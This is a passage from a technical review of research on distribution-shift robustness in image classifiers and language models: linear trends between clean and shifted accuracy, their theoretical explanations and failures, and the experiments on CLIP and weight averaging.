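To isolate the effect of dataset size, Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as a thirty-second of the usual ImageNet training set. Training on more images raised accuracy but not effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Training on fewer categories didn't change effective robustness either. More of the same data moved a network along the line, which suggests that the larger models' gains came from something else about their data, or appear only at larger sizes.

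One straight line does not fit every test. On ImageNet-A, models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, while for more accurate models each extra percentage point of clean accuracy came with a gain of at least 8 points. The trend bends because the test is made of photographs that one particular network got wrong. Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines on either side of the bend, because a single line would have made ordinary networks look unusually robust or fragile depending on their clean accuracy.

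### How widely the line holds

All of those models were ImageNet classifiers, and most were neural networks of similar design. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the survey to other tasks and much older methods. They trained more than 3,000 models, including large neural networks, random forests and nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the label of the most similar training image. They then plotted each model's accuracy on the familiar data against its accuracy on the shifted data, using the probit scale.

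| Training data | What changes in the shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | a newly collected test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | images taken from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | the rebuilt test set (ImageNetV2) | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
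| Rendered household objects | lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | new camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | new camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

The older methods fell on the same lines as the neural networks. Miller and colleagues also varied model size, training settings and the amount of training data, and tested networks after every pass through the data. All of these changes moved models along the same line. A half-trained network therefore had about the same accuracy under shift as a fully trained one with the same clean accuracy.

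A high R² does not guarantee that models with equal clean scores are equally robust, because R² also depends on how widely the models' scores are spread. Suppose the log-odds under shift have a standard deviation of 1 across models. An R² of 0.995 then leaves a typical deviation of 0.07 from the line, or about 2 points for a model near 50%. An R² of 0.95 leaves 0.22, or between 5 and 6 points. Differences of this size can matter to someone choosing between two models, even when the correlation looks almost perfect in a plot.

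On some shifts the linear trend was weak or absent. Camelyon17 tests whether models can detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The spread remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so luck in a single run can't explain it. On this shift, clean accuracy barely predicts which models will work at another hospital, so effective robustness has no meaningful baseline.

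Random noise added to CIFAR-10 images also produced a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. The R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images, which may help explain why the line appears.

Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a different and usually larger dataset, sometimes changed the trend. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images stayed on the usual trend, with higher scores on both tests. On the wildlife photographs, they followed a separate trend. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without any CIFAR-10 training also departed from the usual trend, and their accuracy dropped less on the new test set. They couldn't have learned patterns peculiar to the CIFAR-10 training data, which partly explains the smaller drop. Their accuracy still fell, so some of the drop must have another cause.

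### The same test on text

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, made the same comparison with language models. They tested more than 350 models, from 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and on 15 other question-answering datasets. They used F1 on SQuAD as the clean score and average F1 over the other datasets as the score under shift. F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one.

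They fitted the baseline trend to fully fine-tuned models, meaning models with all their parameters trained further on SQuAD. The architecture and size of these models made little difference to effective robustness. The method of adapting a model to the task mattered more.

| Way of adapting the model | Position relative to the trend |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, with an added layer that marks the answer in the passage | the baseline |
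| Fine-tuning only a small share of the parameters | no noticeable difference from tuning all of them |
| Two methods designed for robustness, RXF and FreeLB | on the trend |
| Fine-tuning with the added layer on a few examples | close to the trend |
| Fine-tuning on a few examples in which the model writes out the answer | above the trend |
| Prompting with a few solved examples or none, without further training | well above the trend |

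The best fine-tuned model and the best model prompted with examples had similar scores on the other datasets, but the fine-tuned one was more than 10 points better on SQuAD. The last row therefore doesn't mean that prompted models got more questions right on the other datasets. Someone who needed a model for those datasets would have had little reason to prefer either, although their effective robustness differed a great deal.

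A second result also suggests that fine-tuning causes the difference. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of SQuAD examples used to fine-tune GPT models from 16 to 1,024, effective robustness fell, which is consistent with the models becoming specialised to SQuAD.

Some of the datasets, such as English exam questions from China, may be harder than SQuAD, so the size of the drop is a less informative measure of a model's robustness than it is on ImageNetV2. Comparisons between two models with equal SQuAD scores avoid this problem because both are tested on the same questions.

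AI agents usually run on prompted models that haven't been fine-tuned on the benchmark, so the prompted group is the closer precedent for them. In this group too, SQuAD scores predicted scores on other datasets well. But the trend line was higher than the one for fine-tuned models, so judging prompted models against that lower line would have shown effective robustness in nearly all of them.

### Newer models

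The image classifiers in these surveys date from 2021 or earlier. Later models have included much larger exceptions. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fitted a line to the baseline scores that Taori and colleagues had collected, using the average over five natural shifts, and got

logit(P) = 0.76 × logit(C) − 1.49.

At a clean accuracy of 70%, the line gives 30% under shift, exactly what the ordinary ResNet-50 scored. A ResNet-50 version of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, scored 60% on ImageNet and 44% under shift, about 20 points above the line.

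For image classifiers that differ mainly in size, accuracy under shift still follows clean accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025) measures accuracy as a change to the image grows gradually stronger. Larger models lost less accuracy, but the number of parameters explained none of this improvement after the researchers removed the part of the shifted score that clean accuracy predicts.

Clean performance is also a strong predictor for language models. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compares ways to predict a model's loss (the error that training reduces) on computer code, an unfamiliar kind of text. The candidate predictors were the model's loss on familiar text and five measures of how its internal vectors are arranged. Loss on familiar text was the better predictor. One of the five measures had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss on code, but adding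 any of them to the prediction raised R² by no more than 0.02.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) fine-tunes language models on one dataset, tests them on several others, and correlates their scores on the shifted datasets after removing the effect of their score on the original dataset. The remaining correlation between two shifted datasets measures whether models that do better on one than their original score predicts also do so on the other. This is a natural way to test whether effective robustness is a general property of a model or specific to one shift.

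The retention reading has less consistent support. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) measures how often language models give the same answer when a question is paraphrased. Among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters, accuracy and consistency rose together, with a correlation of 0.79. Among models with up to 15 billion, the correlation was −0.51, so more accurate models tended to change their answers more often. Consistency differs from the retention ratio because it also counts repeated wrong answers, which may help weak models. Each point in the analysis is one model on one dataset, so differences between the datasets could also affect these correlations.

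### Prediction and cause

A survey can establish that clean scores predict scores under a given shift, for models like those in the survey. That may be all someone needs to know when choosing between ready-made models. But a change that raises the clean score won't necessarily raise the shifted score. A model that memorised the answers to the clean test would score 100% on it and gain nothing on new photographs. It would fall far below the trend, and the surveys contain few models like it because researchers normally keep test images out of the training data.

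Miller and colleagues came closer to an experiment when they gave the same kind of model more training images. Both scores rose, so the extra images must have caused both gains. But the higher clean score may not have caused the higher shifted score. The model may instead have learned from the images to recognise shapes that are useful on both tests.

Comparisons between models from different laboratories are harder to interpret. The networks trained on Instagram images differ from standard ones in the number of images, the kind of photographs and the labels, and a survey can't show which of these differences put them 1.5 points above the trend. Even a comparison between two versions of the same network isolates the effect of a method only if the rest of the training was the same.

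Effective robustness also depends on which models researchers used to fit the line. Suppose a new training method adds 5 points under shift and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. The first model to use it has an effective robustness of +5. If every laboratory then adopts the method and researchers refit the line to the new models, the line moves up by 5 points and the first model's effective robustness falls to zero, although the method still helps as much as before.

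## Why the trend appears, and when it fails

Classical theory only limits how far apart a model's scores on two sets of photographs can be, and the limit is looser when the sets differ more. When they differ a lot, the theory allows models with equal clean scores to have very different scores under shift, so it doesn't explain why the scores in the surveys fall so close to a line. The two main explanations are based on how similar the models are and on the geometry of the data.

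### Models that fail on the same photographs

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), Mania and Sra start from the observation that image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. A stronger classifier rarely fails on a photograph that a weaker one gets right. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs, and this happened on fewer than 9% of the photographs for every pair and on fewer than 5% for about three-quarters of the pairs.

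Their other condition is that the shift is mild, meaning that if we group the photographs by which of any three models classify them correctly, each group's share of the photographs changes only moderately from one test to the other. The groups that all three models get right or all three get wrong are exempt, because a change in either share raises or lowers all three scores equally.

Suppose models A, B and C classify 60, 70 and 80 of 100 photographs correctly, and each stronger model gets right every photograph that a weaker one does. The photographs then fall into only four groups, according to which models classify them correctly.

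| Classified correctly by | Clean test | Mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| B and C only | 10 | 12 | 40 |
| C only | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| none of them | 20 | 27 | 10 |
| **Score of A** | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| **Score of B** | 70% | 62% | 90% |
| **Score of C** | 80% | 73% | 90% |

Under the mild shift, a straight line through A and C predicts 61.5% for B, half a point below its actual score. All three models lose between 7 and 10 points, mostly because the group that every model gets right has shrunk and the group that none gets right has grown. So accuracy can fall sharply while the models stay almost on a line. Real test sets show a similar change. According to *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022), a major source of the drop is that shifted test sets contain more images with high "confusion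 scores", a model-based measure of difficulty.

The severe shift is Mania and Sra's example of how the line can fail. In it, the group that separates B from A quadruples and the group that separates C from B disappears, so B is 20 points above the line through A and C.

A mild shift doesn't guarantee the trend if the models make unrelated mistakes. Mania and Sra construct three models that err independently, again with clean scores of 60%, 70% and 80%, and a shift no larger than the one they measured between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Under this shift the models score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the middle model comes last, 16 points below the line. If each stronger model had been right wherever a weaker one was, the same amount of shift could have moved the middle model at most 5.5 points off the line.

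These conditions guarantee a looser fit than the surveys found. Even with reversals on at most 5% of photographs, three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% could be about 4 points from the best line, whereas the real ImageNet models were within about 1 point of the probit trend. Mania and Sra also don't explain why models are so similar. Their theory can't predict a trend for a new shift, because checking that the shift is mild requires the models' results on the shifted data.

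The theory suggests ways for a new model to be more robust than its predecessors. If the line has a slope above 1, a model can stay on it and lose fewer points simply by having a higher clean score. This counts as robustness on the retention reading, but the model has no effective robustness. A model can also be right on a group of photographs that the shift makes much more common, perhaps because its developers trained it on different data.

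Finally, a model can make different mistakes from its predecessors. Suppose model D gets only 50 of the 60 easiest photographs right, but also gets right all 20 that A, B and C all get wrong. Its clean score is 70%, like B's. If its success rate within each group stays the same, it scores about 69% under the mild shift, 7 points above the line, even though the shift changes no group's size by more than 35%. Mania and Sra guess that CLIP, the large exception among the image classifiers, is such a model.

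### A line from bell curves

Miller and colleagues offer a second account, which explains why the line is straight on the probit scale. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and each input x is a list of d numbers. The inputs in a class scatter around the centre yμ with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the class from the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and

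m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

Here m is the distance from the centre of a class to the classifier's boundary, in units of noise. The probit scale inverts Φ, so the classifier's clean accuracy on that scale is m.

Now let the shift multiply the centre by α and the noise by γ, and also push the centre a distance β in a random direction Δ. The new accuracy on the probit scale is

(α/γ) × m + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

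The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the random direction. With many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so this factor is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 in Miller and colleagues' simulation with 100,000 dimensions. This leaves a straight line with slope α/γ, which is exact if β is zero. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 84.1% accuracy falls to 75.8%, and one with 97.7% falls to 91.9%.

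The training method affects the result only through m. This would explain why half-trained and fully trained networks are on the same line. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but in the simulation, nearest-neighbour and other non-linear methods also followed the line. However, this is a toy model of photographs. It predicts, for example, that a classifier with 50% accuracy stays at 50%, while fitting real trends usually requires an additional offset.

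It is mainly useful for showing which changes break the line, such as a shift whose direction isn't random. An attacker who knows a classifier can point Δ straight against its weights, which changes the cosine between them from about 0.003 to −1, while a classifier with unrelated weights loses almost no accuracy. Adversarial tests on real images show a similar split. Classifiers with ordinary training get almost nothing right, while adversarially trained ones can do much better at a similar clean accuracy. Miller and colleagues accept that adversarial shifts don't follow the trend. So the trend isn't universal, but it could still hold for shifts that nobody has aimed at a particular model.

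Pretraining can instead move a model above the line if the additional data contain information about Δ, because the weights are then no longer independent of Δ.

The linear trend can also fail when the original noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Suppose one classifier uses a feature with a signal of 2 and noise of 2, and another uses a feature with a signal of 0.2 and noise of 0.2. Both features have a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, so both classifiers are 84% accurate. If the shift adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features, the first classifier falls only to 81%, while the second falls to 58%. This may explain why the trend fits poorly when random noise is added to CIFAR-10 images.

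### Scale and extrapolation

Neither account determines which scale to use. For the 66 ImageNet models, Mania and Sra report an R² of 0.988 for a straight line in plain percentages and 0.998 for one on the probit scale. A line with two straight segments in plain percentages reaches 0.997, so the probit scale's close fit is weak evidence for the Gaussian account.

The choice of scale matters little within the range of the reference models' clean scores. Outside that range, it can make a model appear effectively robust when it isn't, because a straight line in log-odds is a curve in plain percentages. Suppose that a perturbation lowers every model's log-odds of success by 1. Researchers fit a straight line on each of three scales to four reference models, with clean scores of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. They then test a new model with a clean score of 90%. Its log-odds also fall by 1, so it scores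 77% under perturbation.

| Scale of the fitted line | Prediction at 60% clean | Prediction at 90% clean | Apparent effective robustness of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain percentages | 36% | 63% | +14 points |
| Probit | 36% | 74% | +3 points |
| Log-odds | 36% | 77% | 0 |

The line fitted in plain percentages is within about a point of all four reference models, so the error can't be seen from the fit. The error can also go the other way. If the true relation were straight in plain percentages, a typical model at 90% would score 63%, and a log-odds trend would make it look 14 points less robust than it is. Researchers often most want to judge the strongest new model, which is also the most likely to be outside the reference range.

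When the trend is curved, a model can also gain effective robustness through a useless trick that Miller and colleagues describe. If the model that scores 90% and 77% replaces a random half of its answers with guesses among 1,000 categories, its scores fall to about 45% and 38%. Under the rule above, a typical model at 45% scores only 23% under perturbation, so the altered model has an effective robustness of about +15 points. An agent whose scaffold crashed on half of all runs, with or without the perturbation, would see a similar increase.

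### When higher clean scores go with lower shifted ones

On some data the trend is negative, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the standard test set have lower accuracy on shifted data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the background, because cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. Such a shortcut is called a spurious correlation.

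Suppose the background points to the right animal in 90% of the clean photographs but only 30% of the shifted ones, while the animal's shape points to the right answer in 80% of both. A classifier that uses only the shape scores 80% on both tests. A classifier that uses the background for a random half of the photographs and the shape for the rest scores 85% on the clean test and 55% under shift, so it loses five points under shift for each point it gains on the clean test.

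In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this kind of trade-off in practice on Camelyon17, the tumour images on which Miller and colleagues had found no usable trend. (ID, or in-distribution, data is the clean data, and OOD, or out-of-distribution, data is the shifted data.) They took ten networks with different random starting points and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better on the familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. The range of clean scores was narrow, so they trained another 24,000 classifiers with a method that pushes each to use different features. With these, it was much clearer that accuracy on the new hospital fell as accuracy on the familiar ones rose, though in some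 networks it rose at first.

When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary classifiers with ten passes and pooled the networks, the decline disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. They argue that earlier surveys missed inverse trends because those surveys chose models for their high clean scores and then compared across networks. They also found inverse trends, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets with ordinary training methods.

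This refutes the idea that improving the clean score is always enough. It is weaker evidence against the trends Miller and colleagues reported, since networks stayed on those lines throughout training. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common inverse trends are. They also note that the best methods for Camelyon17, which build in knowledge of the task, beat all the classifiers they trained on both tests. The trade-off therefore applies to a particular way of training and is not a fixed property of the data.

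Mistakes in the training labels can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks, with and without random label errors, on satellite images in which the region was spuriously correlated with the label. Without errors, clean and shifted accuracy rose together. With label noise at a probability of 0.5, shifted accuracy fell as clean accuracy rose among networks that had memorised every training label. The relation was still positive, but weaker, among networks that had not fully memorised the noisy labels. In a similar experiment with coloured digits, the relation turned negative only at the higher noise levels.

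Sanyal and colleagues argue that a network that memorises a wrong label has to use features irrelevant to the task, because the relevant ones can't account for that label. The irrelevant features hardly matter on clean data, but the shift changes them. The researchers prove that a linear classifier's error under shift can grow with the number of irrelevant features it uses and with the smallest weight it gives them, provided that the shift pushes against those weights and many inputs are close to the decision boundary. In their simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised accuracy on clean data and lowered it on shifted data.

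This result requires wrong labels, memorisation and a shift in the irrelevant features all at once, and a noise level of 0.5 is severe. But it means a trend among models trained on carefully labelled data may not extend to models that have memorised a noisy dataset.

### Whether a strong line is a sign of a weak test

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) accept that the trend is common but question what it means. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious correlations, and show that the trend disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the widely used benchmarks they audited still show the trend. They argue that these benchmarks are easy in one important respect, because shortcuts that work on the clean data also work on the shifted data.

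Stanford HAI illustrates the danger with a classifier for collapsed lungs. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the classifier learned to look for the tube. If patients in the shifted test set also have tubes, accuracy could follow the usual trend while the classifier remains useless for undiagnosed patients.

The measured trends still hold under this objection, but researchers can conclude less from them. ImageNetV2 is still a fair test of whether a classifier works on newly collected photographs, but it provides little evidence about shortcuts that fail elsewhere. The recommendation to prefer benchmarks without a line won't always select ones that test for shortcuts, because label noise and uneven random noise can also destroy the line.

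A trend line can also hide failures within a single test set. Suppose a stronger model correctly classifies 60 of 70 ordinary photographs, up from 40, but only 10 of 30 photographs with misleading backgrounds, down from 15. Its total still rises from 55 to 70. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for subsets on which stronger models do worse, and found some that contained more than half of the shifted examples. A search through thousands of images could find a few such subsets by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because of the subsets' size and the recognisable content their images share. The trend over the whole test set still holds, but it depends on the mix of images, and could bend or reverse if images like those in the subsets became more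 common.

### Establishing a trend for a new kind of test

Mania and Sra's account requires only that each answer is right or wrong, so it could apply to agents. Researchers can check half of it from clean results alone, by counting the tasks that a weaker agent solves and a stronger one fails. They need more than one attempt per task, because an agent that solves every task half the time will succeed in one run and fail in a second, independent run on about 25% of tasks, far more than for any pair of ImageNet models.

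The other half depends on the perturbation, so researchers have to check it for each kind separately. A failed tool call may hurt all agents in much the same way, while a renamed data field may mainly hurt those that learned the old name in training. We could infer nothing about the second from a straight trend for the first, and an average over both could look straight even if one of them sloped downward. Prompts that an attacker has optimised against one model, like those of Zhu and colleagues, are even less likely to follow a common trend.

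For each kind of perturbation, researchers need reference agents with clean scores both above and below that of the agent they are judging, and they need to report how widely the reference agents scatter around the fitted line. If agents with equal clean scores typically differ by 10 points under the perturbation, an effective robustness of +5 points is unremarkable. If there is no trend, effective robustness is meaningless, and the raw clean and perturbed scores are more informative.

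## Experiments on what lifts a model above the trend

CLIP was the first model to rise far above the ImageNet trend. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together and dissimilar otherwise. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a lemon", and CLIP picks the one that fits best. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples of the task.

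The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, about as many as an ordinary ResNet-101. At that clean accuracy, the trend line of Crabbé and colleagues predicts an average accuracy of 35% over five natural shifts, but CLIP averaged 73.3%.

This left the cause open, because CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in its data, captions and training objective, and had not been trained on ImageNet. To see what ImageNet training does, Radford and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's image features using ImageNet's labelled photographs. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years, but average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, whose photographs most resemble ImageNet's, but fell by 4.7 points on the drawings and sculptures of ImageNet-R and by 3.8 points on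 ObjectNet.

They also fitted classifiers to CLIP's image features using small numbers of labelled photographs. With 16 photographs per category, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but did worse under distribution shift. The two models can be compared without a trend line because they have the same clean score and use the same image features.

### Which part of CLIP matters

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes separately.

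| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Captions during training | the same photographs with captions or with category labels | little or none |
| Wording of the captions at test time | more than a hundred runs with different wordings | none beyond what random guessing produces |
| Contrastive objective (matching pairs) | several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images | little or none |
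| Number of training images | earlier experiments with random subsets | none |
| Kind of training images | ImageNet photographs or a broader Flickr collection | large |

To test the captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They then trained one ResNet-50 to match these photographs with their text and another to predict their category labels. Both followed roughly the same trend, far below CLIP. Starting from the original CLIP's text network, which was trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

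Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping a broad set of photographs and removing almost all the language. A CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, scored 37.9% on ImageNet and 19.9% on average under shift. They trained another network on the photographs alone, teaching it to recognise two altered copies of the same picture as a pair, and then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. This network scored 35.7% and 18.8%, with effective robustness close to that of the CLIP model. Captions therefore helped mainly by making a broad collection of photographs usable without hand labelling.

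Some wordings of the test captions seemed to raise effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing random guesses into a model's predictions has the same effect without improving the model.

Fang and colleagues relied on experiments by Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues for the effect of the number of images. In those experiments, training on smaller random subsets of the data moved models down the trend line. A random half of ImageNet contains the same kinds of photographs in the same proportions as the whole, so a network trained on it learns much the same features, but less well, and makes more mistakes on both tests. Training on a different collection can teach a network something new, such as what a lemon looks like in a drawing. This can raise accuracy on drawings a great deal while barely changing accuracy on ordinary photographs, which lifts the model above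 the line.

This argument applies only to adding data of the kind in the clean test, and the amount of other data may still matter. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues pre-trained networks on random fractions of JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. Peak effective robustness during fine-tuning rose with the size of the fraction and then levelled off. The evidence from ImageNet subsets therefore doesn't rule out that the number of CLIP's training images contributed to its effective robustness. But that many images aren't necessary, since models trained on YFCC's 15 million photographs are also above the trend.

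### How fine-tuning uses up the advantage

Andreassen and colleagues also fine-tuned networks pre-trained on JFT on ImageNet, and tested them after every pass through the training data. Effective robustness rose and then declined. By the end of fine-tuning, it had disappeared on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random weights never showed significant effective robustness.

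Effective robustness declined even though the networks' accuracy rose on both tests throughout, because accuracy on the shifted photographs rose less than the trend line predicts from the gain in clean accuracy. Someone who needed the network for photographs like those in ImageNetV2 would therefore choose the fully fine-tuned version, even though it had no effective robustness left.

One of these networks also supports Fang and colleagues' conclusion about language. Andreassen and colleagues took a JFT network, which had learned from category labels rather than captions, and tested it on ImageNet without fine-tuning by matching JFT categories to ImageNet ones. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower than CLIP's, but its effective robustness was the same.

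These networks also provided a test of Mania and Sra's guess that CLIP is above the line because it makes different mistakes. All the ordinary models in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's test photographs. The best JFT network, at the peak of its effective robustness, got 10% of these right, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. Both were also right unusually often where more accurate models were wrong. This fits the guess, but unusual mistakes aren't sufficient for effective robustness, because CLIP still made them after fine-tuning removed nearly all its advantage on ImageNetV2.

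Forgetting the pre-training task can't be the whole explanation for the decline in effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues tested this explanation with a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet photographs into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but preserved no more effective robustness.

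### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple way to keep much of the advantage, which they call WiSE-FT. If θ₀ is the list of weights in zero-shot CLIP and θ₁ the list after fine-tuning, the new model has the weights

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

They recommend α = 0.5, the plain average. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either original.

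The table gives their accuracies for the best CLIP model. The effective robustness figures are calculated from two published trend lines, one from Andreassen and colleagues for ImageNetV2 and one from Crabbé and colleagues for the average of five shifts.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Average of five shifts | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness, five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
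| Zero-shot | 76.2% | 70.1% | 73.3% | +5.9 | +38 |
| Only the last layer trained on ImageNet | 85.4% | 75.9% | 71.8% | +0.1 | +25 |
| All layers fine-tuned on ImageNet | 86.2% | 76.8% | 68.6% | −0.1 | +21 |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights | 86.8% | 79.5% | 76.9% | +1.8 | +28 |

Fine-tuning removes all of the advantage on ImageNetV2 but only part of the average advantage across the five shifts. The last column probably overstates what remains, because one of the shifts is ImageNet-A, where the trend is curved and a straight line underpredicts the performance of very accurate models. The choice of shifts and baseline may also explain why Radford and colleagues found the benefit almost gone after training on ImageNet, whereas Crabbé and colleagues found that a significant part remained.

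The averaged network beats both of the networks it was made from on ImageNet and on the five shifts. Choosing one of those two at random for each photograph would give the midpoint of their scores, about 81% on ImageNet and 71% under shift, so mixing answers doesn't explain the gain. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, averaging raised accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points on six further shifts, including satellite images, wildlife photographs and video, and lowered it by at most 0.3 points on the clean test.

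When the fine-tuned and zero-shot models differ only in the last layer, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot model more confident under distribution shift, so the averaged output tended to follow the more reliable model in each case. This argument no longer applies exactly when all layers are fine-tuned. Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random weights typically produces a network that does no better than guessing. Averaging apparently works here because the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one, but there is no full explanation.

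Their experiments also show that models with nearly equal clean accuracy can differ in robustness. Two fine-tuning runs whose learning rates differed by a factor of ten were 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart under distribution shift. A team that chose its settings by ImageNet accuracy alone would have missed this difference.

Fine-tuning choices may have different effects in other settings. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports 73% robustness on unfamiliar kinds of images after training all layers and 61% after training only the last, the opposite of the order in the table for the five shifts. But these figures don't measure effective robustness, so they don't show which method does better at equal clean accuracy. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages the weights of early and late versions of a fine-tuned language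 model to combine the early version's varied answers with the late version's accuracy on mathematics problems. Its gains therefore aren't evidence of robustness to perturbation.

### Failures that pre-training can and can't fix

The advantage of pre-training also depends on why a model fails. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) compared 55 pre-trained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with a trend fitted to 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some pre-trained models were far above the trend on sketches, but on ImageNetV2 the best was only 1.8 points above it, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on 2 billion captioned images.

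Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of an image by a weight and adds up the results. In training, each update to the weights is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. If a feature is zero in every training image, its weight therefore never changes. Suppose that all the training photographs were taken by day and one feature responds only to street lights at night. Its final weight is whatever it was at the start, so pre-training can determine how the classifier behaves at night. The training data alone determine its behaviour on daytime photographs, provided that training runs until the error stops falling. In general,

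final weights = part fixed by the training data + part of the starting weights perpendicular to every training input.

This suggests that pre-training helps with inputs unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. It shouldn't help if the shifted data contain only familiar inputs in different proportions. For example, if the training photographs already included a few cows on sand, pre-training shouldn't help a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background.

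Real networks are far more complicated than this classifier, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the prediction on altered versions of ImageNet. In two versions, the test contained nothing new. One tinted the images with colours that matched the category in training but not in the test, and the other changed how common each category was. Pre-trained models had almost no effective robustness on either. Two other versions tested the models on tints absent from training or on upside-down images, and the pre-trained models were well above the trend. The same pattern appeared within ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, where pre-training helped more on images that a classifier could easily tell apart from ImageNet's.

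Misleading patterns in the fine-tuning data need a different remedy. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so models that predict hair colour learn to rely on gender. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole collection barely improved its effective robustness on the group where it did worst. The researchers then built a set of 64 pictures, all of women, pairing each original with a copy in which only the hair colour was changed. Fine-tuning on this set gave both high accuracy and high effective robustness. Models trained from scratch on such pictures were also robust, but much less accurate, so the small set worked well only because the model had already learned about other faces in pre-training.

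### The choice of clean test

All of these experiments measure clean accuracy on ImageNet or a similar labelled dataset. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, object that this favours models trained on other data. An ImageNet model gets a high clean score partly because the test photographs resemble its training photographs. A CLIP model lacks this advantage, so its clean score is low relative to its general ability, and its accuracy on shifted data looks high in comparison.

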